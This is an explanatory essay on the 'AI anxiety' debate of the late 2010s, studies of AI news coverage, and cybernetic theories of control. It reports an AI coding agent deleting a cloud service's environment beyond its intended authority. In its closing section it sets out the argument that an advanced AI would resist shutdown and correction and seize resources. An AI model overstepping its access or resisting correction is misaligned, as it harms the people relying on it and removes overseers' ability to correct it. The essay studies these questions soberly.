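# Are humans in control of their technology? The "AI anxiety" debate of the late 2010s and what control means for complex systems

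## The question and the public debate of 2014 to 2019

AI anxiety is the public fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will get out of human control. The phrase reached a wide readership on 27 December 2015, when The Washington Post published "The A.I. Anxiety", a feature by its reporter Joel Achenbach. Achenbach wrote that some of the most serious thinkers on Earth were wondering "whether we remain fully in control of our inventions". The Week also ran an abridged version, *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that appears in the feature, responded on its website the same day. *Who's In Control?* (Conn, 2015) reworded the point as "Are we fully in control of our technology?" and added that the press often overlooked less dramatic matters, such as how much destruction a simple error in an algorithm could already cause.

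AI is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing a move in a game. Most of the advances that excited or alarmed people in these years came from machine learning, in which programmers choose an objective and a large body of examples instead of writing out the rules a system will follow. A training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers until its output scores well on that objective. The developers know how the system was trained and can measure its results, but they usually cannot tell what it has learned by inspecting it.

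Achenbach began with an extreme scenario from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, in which somebody programs a machine to make paper clips. The machine keeps getting smarter without acquiring human values. It reaches superintelligence, meaning that it is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and converts everything on Earth into paper clips, including people. Nobody in the story is malicious, and the machine does not malfunction. In similar examples from Bostrom, engineers order a machine never to harm humans, and it prevents any humans from being born, or they order it to make people smile, and it puts electrodes in everyone's facial muscles. Bostrom meant these as thought experiments, not forecasts. They are runaway scenarios, in which an AI system pursues its own course and people cannot stop it. The research problem behind them is the control problem, which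 is how to ensure that a highly capable AI system does what people intend and that people can still correct it.

Achenbach reported that most full-time AI researchers thought such fears premature, and that many compared the subject to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Daniela Rus, who directed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told him that the matter rarely came up. Self-driving cars still needed precise maps and had trouble with heavy traffic, rain and snow. This argument about timing gives a reason not to hurry, but it leaves open whether a much more capable machine would stay under control once somebody built one.

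Achenbach then raised a more immediate worry, "superstupidity". Modern societies rely on complex systems, whose many interacting parts make their overall behaviour hard to predict, and often no single person understands how such a system is working at a given moment. The examples were a deepwater oil well blowout, a nuclear reactor meltdown, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points within minutes. Boris Katz, another MIT researcher, attributed the danger to people who let machines act on sensor data under rules that nobody has fully thought through. Only the flash crash depended on software that made decisions, so Achenbach's worry was wider than AI. It also moved the discussion towards the harm that AI or automated systems already do, such as biased decisions or fatal accidents.

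### From a film review to a fatal car crash

Achenbach thought that the spread of the worry had as much to do with media relations as with technology, and the events of 2014 partly support this. In April, 33 people met at the home of Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, to discuss technological threats to human existence, and decided to form the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark also recruited Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek to write an article with him. The Independent published it as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, tied to a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) posted a notice of it on 6 May. The four called AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but CNBC's headline mentioned only the danger, attributing to Hawking the claim that AI could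 end mankind.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and became a New York Times bestseller. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long New Yorker profile, called this curious for so dense a work. The book's central idea is the "intelligence explosion", a speculative event in which an AI system learns to improve itself and soon far exceeds the human mind. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla, told his Twitter followers that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended the book. People who worked in AI were mostly more skeptical. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Khatchadourian observed that AI systems at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door.

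The institute's first open letter, announced on 11 January 2015 (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015), was much milder than the headlines around it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hawking, Musk and Bostrom signed, but so did Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, so a signature is poor evidence that somebody feared superintelligence. Four days later, Musk gave 10 million dollars for research grants, most of it for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims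 to save world from evil AI* reported that the grants went to 37 projects. One of them, for 136,000 dollars, concerned ways to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

The second open letter, of 28 July 2015, was about weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) does not mention superintelligence. It argues that weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention were feasible within years and would be cheap enough to end up on the black market, so governments should ban offensive ones before an arms race began. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that by the next day more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed it.

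In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that had learned the board game Go largely by machine learning, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators disagreed about how significant the win was. *Should We Be Afraid Of Intelligent Computers?* (Westphal, 2016) reported the reassuring view that it was impressive but that HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, was still far off. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises a comparison of 57 articles, which found that Chinese newspapers presented AlphaGo as harmless more often than American ones did.

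In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers at Asilomar in California. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) describes the meeting as a sequel to one in Puerto Rico two years earlier. The Asilomar meeting produced 23 short statements, the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which cover topics such as personal privacy, explaining any harm an AI system causes, and strict control over systems that improve themselves. Later that year Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio adopted the phrase "AI anxiety" for a fear that they attributed to overlooking the people and institutions around every AI system.

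The best-remembered quarrel of that year took place in July. Musk had told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, also recounts Musk's version of the paper clip story, in which an investment fund tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms makers and starts a war. Vanian took this for a warning about unethical use, which is an odd reading, since the fund asked only for a good return.

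A series of real incidents followed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The same month, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) describes an analysis of five major American newspapers, which found that attention to ethics in AI coverage rose dramatically from 2017 to 2018. The timing is consistent with these events influencing coverage, but a count of topics cannot show which ones did.

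### Thirty years of the New York Times

Anecdotes like these can exaggerate how frightened the press was. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) tried to measure it. They collected everything The New York Times had published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million articles, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents a time to read them. Three workers separately rated how far each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes (better healthcare, easier work) and concerns (lost jobs, military uses, loss of control) it raised from a list.

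Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they point to the revival of neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years they studied, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Hopes for AI in healthcare also rose, while complaints that AI was making too little progress, which had peaked in 1988, became less common.

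The tripling is based on little data. Workers marked only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could change the figure for any one year, especially in the 1980s, when AI articles were scarce. A paragraph also counted if only one worker marked it. Fast and Horvitz tested that rule on one other concern, military applications, by reading the marked paragraphs. With one vote, 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed the concern. With two votes all of them did, but the stricter rule missed 41% of the genuine cases, so they chose the one-vote rule to avoid missing any. If the same error rate held for loss of control, which they did not check, about one mention in five would be spurious. A constant error rate would inflate the level without creating a trend, but workers could have distorted the trend if they misread recent articles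 more easily than old ones.

The label is also broad, and could cover both runaway scenarios and Achenbach's superstupidity. The instructions gave Skynet, the hostile network of the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina* as examples of loss of control. But a 2009 passage that Fast and Horvitz quote is about scientists who worry about computer systems that do a growing share of society's work, from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone.

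To check whether one newspaper can represent the public, the two authors trained a simple classifier on the workers' labels and ran it on five years of posts from Reddit, an online forum. Mentions of losing control rose there in much the same way. This is somewhat reassuring, although a classifier trained on those labels also picks up their mistakes. The data also end in mid-2016, a few months after AlphaGo's win and before Asilomar, the quarrel and the crashes.

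### Headlines before and after ChatGPT

Only shorter studies, with different methods, cover the later years. Sanguinetti and Palomo analysed 1,682 headlines about AI from five national and five regional newspapers in five countries. The headlines covered the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their number rose from 273 in the first period to 1,409 in the second. Most were still positive, but positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%.

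They also built an "AI anxiety index". By "AI anxiety" they mean a way of writing that makes AI look like an alien (autonomous, opaque and independent of people), which is narrower than public fear. The index combines nine features of a headline, including whether AI is the grammatical subject of a verb that normally takes a human one, whether the headline refers to the future or to uncertainty, whether it mentions a threat such as an uprising or human obsolescence, and how few real people, places and organisations it names. After ChatGPT, the index rose by 10.6% overall, but it rose by 61% in the regional papers and fell by 7% in the national ones. The rise tended to be larger in papers whose AI coverage had grown most. Sanguinetti and Palomo suspect that newsrooms new to the subject wrote about AI this way because they had no specialists.

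That explanation is plausible, but the index is rough. Its components are only loosely consistent with one another (the reliability coefficient is 0.59, where researchers commonly want 0.7), some regional papers supplied very few headlines, and a headline can be more alarming than its article. The index also began to fall in both groups in March 2023. The study does establish that a fivefold jump in coverage did not bring a uniform jump in alarm. Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, found a similarly mixed and at times paradoxical picture in 671 British headlines from early 2023. Sanguinetti (2025) concludes that media portrayals of AI have been mostly positive and speculative across the research as a whole.

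AI risk has nevertheless become a regular subject in the business press. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that articles related to AI risk made up 0.31% of The Wall Street Journal in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. Part of the negative tone in American coverage may have little to do with AI, however. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models extract the "moral" and tone of English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15% elsewhere, but the figure was even higher, at 41%, for North American articles on other subjects. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to draw cautionary lessons about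 AI, a gap that shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the general difference in tone. The two models agreed only moderately on which keywords summed up an article's moral, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Counts like these measure what editors chose to print. A newspaper can print more about loss of control because machines have become harder to control, because a famous physicist has written an article, or because a film has opened, and the count looks the same in each case.

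### Who is supposed to be in control

Achenbach's question was whether "we" remain in control, and in the debate that word stood for at least three different parties.

Control can mean that an operator, such as a driver, pilot, trader or soldier, is able to direct a machine, correct it or switch it off in time. Meaningful human control over a weapon is control in this sense, and the Asilomar principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems also concerns this kind of control. The flash crash and the death in Tempe both raise the question of whether the people in charge could have stepped in before the damage was done.

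Developers also need to know whether a system has learned what they wanted it to learn. The signatories of the January 2015 letter had this problem in mind when they asked for AI that does what people want, and so did the participants at Asilomar when they wrote that the goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values. The paper clips and Musk's investment fund are stories about developers who got the objective wrong. A working off switch does not solve the problem, because somebody has to notice that the system has learned the wrong thing before using the switch, and such a system can still do well in every test its developers thought to run.

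Another question is whether society has any say over which technologies it gets. Tegmark described to Achenbach a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom needed to manage it, with almost all the resources going into power. The weapons letter is mostly about this question, although it also talks about human control. In its worst cases, dictators and warlords buy autonomous weapons and have full control over them. The signatories object to such weapons coming onto the market at all. The New York Times raised the question in a headline in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released: "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?"

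Much of the 2017 quarrel came from mixing these up. Zuckerberg defended AI by pointing to healthcare and self-driving cars, useful products that their makers and users could mostly still correct. Musk's example of an investment fund was about an objective that no one had thought through. He had also called for society to have a say, urging the state governors to regulate AI early because rules made after the harm would come too late.

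## What it means to control a complex system

An operator, a software developer and a government have very different means of control, but each has to find out what is happening, choose a response, carry it out, and check whether it worked. Engineers call this repeated cycle a control loop. It is the basic idea of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

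### From a thermostat to a trading desk

Somebody sets a thermostat to 20°C. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, and a switch compares the reading with 20 and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The heating warms the room, which changes the next reading, and the cycle starts again. The device needs no information about why the room got colder, since an open window and a hard frost call for the same response. However, the heating cannot come on until the temperature has already begun to drop, so a thermostat keeps a room near 20°C but rarely exactly at it.

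Suppose a firm buys and sells shares for its clients and wants to keep its own holding below a limit. Its software reads the market price and the size of the holding, compares the holding with the limit, and sends sell orders when the holding is too large. The steps are the same as before, but a market reacts in ways that a room does not. When the software sells, the price falls, and if other firms' programs sell whenever the price falls, the next price the software reads is partly the result of its own last order. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe the same kind of feedback in a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. They count the flash crash of 2010 as another case, although the algorithms behind it were not AI.

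The firm runs a slower loop around this fast one. A risk manager watches a summary of the holding, the losses and the number of orders, and can change the limit or switch the software off. The manager controls the program, which controls the holding, but the manager does not choose individual orders or control the share price. Large organisations have many layers of such loops, and people who ask whether humans are in control of a system are usually asking about one of the outer ones.

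An outer loop can break at any step. The manager's screen may be out of date. The off switch may work and still leave the firm with shares that nobody will buy. The manager may misunderstand what the software does when prices fall, or may have stopped paying attention after months without an alarm. In 1970 Roger Conant and the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby published a theorem that a good regulator has to be a model of whatever it regulates. Chin and colleagues conclude from it that decision-makers need to understand the system well enough to foresee what an intervention will do. Achenbach's "superstupidity" is what happens when nobody has that understanding. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson analyses accidents as failures of loops like these.

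### Ashby's law

Ashby had stated a more basic limit in 1956, the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities, and the law is an arithmetical relation between such numbers. Roughly, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

Ashby set out his law as a game. One player, who represents the outside world, picks a disturbance. The other player, the controller, sees the disturbance and picks a response. A fixed table gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. The law's one assumption about the table is that, for any given response, different disturbances give different outcomes.

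Suppose a controller has 3 possible responses to 12 possible disturbances, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome, so three responses can bring at most 3 disturbances to it. The 12 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, however well the controller chooses its responses. To get the same outcome every time, the controller would need 12 responses, one for each disturbance.

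A crude heater can reach this limit exactly. Suppose the weather cools a room by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and the heater has three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The best policy is to use the lowest setting for drops of 1 to 4 degrees, the middle one for 5 to 8 and the highest for 9 to 12. The room then has four possible outcomes: 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too cold. With twelve settings, the heater could hit the target every time, but three give enough control for somebody who is comfortable up to 4 degrees below it.

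*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, gives the law in logarithmic form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses. In bits (base-2 logarithms), the example gives a minimum of 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. The last term, K, is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response from the controller, as thick walls do for a room. If the walls were thick enough to make the 12 kinds of weather feel like 6, K would be 1 bit and the minimum would fall to two outcomes.

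The law is arithmetic, so no invention can get around it where its assumption holds. The assumption does not hold for an off switch, which turns many different malfunctions into the same outcome, a stopped machine. A supervisor who can only let the machine run or stop it can therefore deal with far more than two kinds of trouble, as long as the stopped state is safe. A stopped paper clip factory is harmless, but a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, and the risk manager who switches off the trading software still owns shares that can lose value.

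The law is less useful for a system like a hospital or a stock market. Nobody can list in advance all the disturbances such a system will meet, so nobody can work out how many responses it needs. The count also ignores how bad each outcome is, so four slightly chilly rooms count the same as three chilly rooms and a fire. And having enough responses doesn't guarantee choosing the right one. Chin and colleagues give the example of a driver who feels the rear wheels slide in a bend and brakes hard to regain full control, which makes the skid worse.

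### Wiener, Samuel and the speed of machines

In Ashby's game the controller always gets its turn before the outcome arrives. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered what happens when the outcome arrives first. Wiener accepted that people may, in principle, be able to understand every part of any machine they build, but noted that understanding takes time. A machine can finish its task long before anybody understands how it was doing it, and by then criticism is useless. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before a slow driver reacts. People therefore keep control only if they can notice a problem, understand it and act on it before the machine does irreversible harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow later called the property that makes this impossible "tight coupling".

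Wiener thought that the weak point was usually information. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but falls over because no signals come back about the position of the legs. Similarly, people may have a working off switch but learn too late that they should have used it. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to maximum output and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unwanted bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner noticed the problem too slowly compared with how fast the damage built up, which can happen even when the machine is not especially fast.

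Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He thought a learning machine might one day decide when to fire the weapons in a nuclear war. Such a machine could train only on war games, and if the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, it might follow a strategy that won under the rules but destroyed the country.

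Wiener cited programs that learned to play checkers as evidence that machines could already surprise their makers. After 10 to 20 hours of practice they could beat their programmer, and so, in Wiener's view, they escaped the programmer's "completely effective control". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a programmer who cannot predict the next move can still end the game at any time. Unpredictability becomes dangerous only when combined with the other two ingredients, a machine too fast to correct and a purpose that is slightly wrong.

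Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote the best-known of those checkers programs, and he replied to Wiener in the same journal that September. In a passage that Today in Science History quotes, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from occasional malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over the world. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

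Samuel was right that the machines had no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on their having one. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to. Samuel also conceded a good deal by allowing for intentions that follow from the programmer's, since people rarely foresee everything that follows from their own instructions. Whoever wrote the rules of chess "put in" every game ever played without knowing any of them. The two men agreed about how machines work but disagreed about whether the people who instruct a machine can be relied on to see in time what it will do. Machine learning has made the results harder to foresee, because developers no longer write out the rules themselves.

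Neither man seems to have persuaded the other. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised a different paper by Wiener as level-headed, largely because Wiener saw no great harm in computers in that paper. Samuel regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Ashby and Wiener both started from an existing goal, such as a constant temperature or a good supply of bottles. Chin and colleagues include the choice of goals in control itself, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Travelling faster than light does not qualify because it is impossible, and winning the lottery does not qualify because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. The goal must also be something that would not happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count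 as controlling the sunrise.

Chin and colleagues deliberately define control by what people can get done, not directly by whether a machine obeys them. Most writers mean control over an AI system, and assume that if people lose it they will also lose the things they care about, such as a reliable food supply. Chin and colleagues start from those things instead. On their account, people could have little direct command over an AI system and still control what matters to them, or lose that control even while every AI system did what its owner wanted.

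They set out four requirements. Somebody must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. There must be a working control loop. The loop must have requisite variety in Ashby's sense. If parts of the system have their own goals, as a company's employees do, those goals must align well enough with the goals of the whole. Each requirement can fail with or without AI, as these cases from their paper illustrate.

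| Requirement | A failure without AI | A failure with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | A tourist refuses to leave the planned route to the airport after the road closes, and loses the whole holiday | After long conversations with chatbots, some users reportedly develop delusions and pursue goals that nobody could reach |
| A working control loop | A party stops campaigning in a district because of a poll taken before a scandal | Police arrest the wrong person after a face recognition system makes a false match |
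| Requisite variety | In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only in office hours, and needed French and Italian help with an incident outside them | The payments company Klarna replaces much of its customer service with an AI assistant, finds that service has got worse, and starts hiring again |
| Aligned sub-goals | Two booksellers' pricing programs react to each other until a book on Amazon costs over 23 million dollars | In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promises a passenger a discount that the airline's policy rules out |

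Ashby's law doesn't distinguish between the variety a system has and the variety it will really use. Chin and colleagues call these "intrinsic variety" and "effective variety". Switzerland had the aircraft and the pilots, so its air force had plenty of intrinsic variety, but control depends on effective variety, and at night the Swiss had none.

Requisite variety and alignment can also conflict. A delivery company can write so many rules for its drivers that they never act against its wishes, but then they cannot improvise when a road floods. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls a version of this the control paradox, in which an organisation may have to give up some control over the details to keep control of what matters most. For example, a shepherd can control a flock while leaving a good dog to direct the individual sheep.

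In this account, control also comes in levels, and it always belongs to someone. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Its captain lost control of the ship and then, when he died, of everything else. The surviving passengers arrived late and without their luggage, but they kept control of the two goals that mattered more to them, staying alive and getting to America. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the company could have lost the ship and still delivered its passengers. Control can also pass to somebody else, as when a driver steals a company's truck.

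Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI that is far short of superintelligence, and that this already happens. Their most persuasive cases are institutions that AI has overwhelmed without taking over anything. Fabricated evidence takes almost no effort to produce and a great deal to check, so courts face more of it than they can examine. Scientific journals and conferences have the same trouble with mass-produced papers. In Ashby's terms, AI has multiplied the disturbances while the number of available responses has stayed the same. The preprint archive arXiv reacted by reducing the disturbances. In computer science, it now considers survey articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. Chin and colleagues also warn that, at the largest scale, many small and sensible decisions to hand work to AI could add up to what other authors call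 gradual disempowerment.

### Does a missed train count?

The conclusion about weak AI follows easily from the definition, perhaps too easily. Near the end of their paper, Chin and colleagues list everyday losses of control: people miss trains, companies damage goods, and governments lose elections. If the definition is broad enough to include a missed train, it is unsurprising that a chatbot can cause a loss of control.

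Chin and colleagues define control more strictly than that list implies. Their definition requires people to achieve their goals reliably, and they state that somebody can be in control of a goal and still fail to reach it. A commuter who catches the train on 99 days out of 100 was still in control on the day they missed it, and had bad luck. The commuter loses control when they can no longer count on catching trains. On this reading, a single failure is not a loss of control, and the missed train should not be on the list.

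The idea of losing control is harder to apply to people who never had it. A company that has always delivered late lacks control, but it has not lost any. People have lost control only if they could once reach a goal that they can't reach now. That is easy to check for Klarna, which had a working customer service department, and much harder for "humanity", which has never reliably avoided wars or epidemics. Some critics deny that anyone controls a society at all. Watson and Brezovec (2025) argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, and recommend watching how it works and shaping its conditions instead of issuing commands. Chin and colleagues reasonably answer that somebody who does this successfully is in control, if imperfectly.

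A more serious weakness is that people can pass the test by wanting less. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as plausible and reliable, and they treat the ability to change goals as part of control. A job seeker who gives up and retires early has changed goals in this way. But a society could also drop one goal after another as each went out of reach, and at every step it would still be setting attainable goals and achieving them. Chin and colleagues can object that the society's higher goals are suffering. That objection holds only as long as the higher goals stay the same, and they themselves worry that recommendation algorithms are already changing those goals.

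The definition also treats all obstacles alike. A company may fail to reach its goal because a pump has broken or because an AI system is working against the people who try to correct it. This difference matters a great deal for the control problem, because a broken pump does not resist repair. So the four requirements work well as a checklist for finding where control failed, but less well as a warning system, which needs to take account of how bad the failure is and whether people can undo it.

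### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons before anyone had defined it precisely. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant facts about its surroundings and to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The second, tracing, requires that the system's conduct can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

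Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. A system might satisfy both with no operator present, if its designers understood it well and built it to respond to the right considerations. A soldier who presses "confirm" whenever a light comes on, with no idea why it comes on, takes part in what the weapon does but adds nothing to meaningful control. Wiener's bottle factory fails on tracking because its owner wanted bottles to sell, but the program responded to output and not to sales. The owner may have understood every line of the program, which would satisfy tracing but would not fix the failure of tracking.

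Chin and colleagues describe a case in which many people were formally in charge. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. The company's internal investigation reportedly found that a generative AI tool had produced the slogan after somebody asked for a phrase to rhyme with an existing one. Seven people had handled the campaign in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. The chief executive lost their job. The tool had produced a rhyme as requested, but the reason not to use it on that date never came up in the process.

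The difficulty with the tracking condition is the word "relevant". The dictators in the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons have machines that respond very well to their reasons, and an investigator could easily trace the killings back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the relevant reasons are moral ones, which excludes a dictator's wishes. But then people who disagree about what is right will also disagree about whether a weapon is under meaningful human control. Chin and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the goodness of goals out of their definition, so a dictator can be fully in control while the victims have lost control.

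In 2022 the philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned an assumption that nearly everyone in this debate shares, that control is good and losing it is bad. Nyholm notes that control can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile, and that its value depends on what someone controls. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI might also be bad. Wiener had drawn the same comparison in 1960 to make a different point, that slaveholders want slaves who are both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. Vacek (2023) replied to Nyholm that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

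Nyholm's moral worry applies only if machines can be, or can represent, something that people ought not to dominate, which is disputed. Di Nucci's practical reason to doubt that more control is always better applies to any machine. A surgeon who had to approve every movement of a surgical robot's motors would have more control over the motors but less over the operation.

### What officials mean by loss of control

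Legislators and regulators need a narrower concept than Chin and colleagues do, because they want to know when to act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control in their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus. Definitions from other industries were little help, since the term can mean a car turning away from the driver's intended path, an aircraft leaving its intended flight path or, in cybersecurity, unauthorised access to personal data.

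Two definitions of loss of control came out of long consultations among many parties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, lists loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. It defines the term as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. A loss of control that people reverse within days could therefore meet the Code's definition but not the report's.

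Stix and colleagues divided loss of control into three degrees instead of setting a single threshold. They charted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Its economic damage is below the level at which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies start to treat an event as a national one. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

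This supplies what the broader definition lacks, but the chart looks more exact than it is. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so the two axes are not really independent, and they caution that the boundaries are rough. Some outcomes also have no obvious place on the chart. For example, if people survived in comfort but permanently lost any say in their future, the outcome would be less severe than extinction. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of the scheme because they considered it too uncertain.

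One event can show how much these definitions differ. In December 2025, according to Chin and colleagues, an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment behind AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Amazon had inadvertently given the agent the authority to do this. The outage lasted more than 13 hours.

Chin and colleagues count the outage as a loss of control, both for Amazon and for the customers who relied on the service, though a low-level one, since Amazon could still pursue its larger goals. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would probably cover it too. The bill's many alternative criteria include an AI system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, and presumably nobody intended the deletion. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition,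 the outage was clearly not a loss of control, because Amazon was able to regain control and did so within a day. The EU Code is harder to apply. The account by Chin and colleagues doesn't suggest that the agent resisted correction or that engineers could not shut it down, but one could argue that people who get an unwanted deletion were not reliably directing the agent. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the outage was a Deviation, unless the losses were far larger than anyone has reported.

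These differences in definition affect which events the authorities hear about. A 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control.

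## The argument that advanced AI could escape control, and its critics

Engineers could repair Amazon's cost-tracking tool because nothing opposed them. The runaway scenarios of the 2010s are about a machine that would oppose the people repairing it, although nobody built it to. The reasoning behind them has three premises, which came from three different writers:

1. A machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual work could also design better machines than people can, and its successors would soon leave human intelligence far behind. I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
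2. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so such a machine need not aim at anything people would welcome. Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Whatever its final goal, a machine usually has a better chance of reaching it if it stays on and has more resources, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown and to gain resources. Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", and Bostrom later named the general idea instrumental convergence.

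If all three hold, such a machine with a slightly wrong goal will have a reason to resist correction and will be better at resisting than people are at correcting it.

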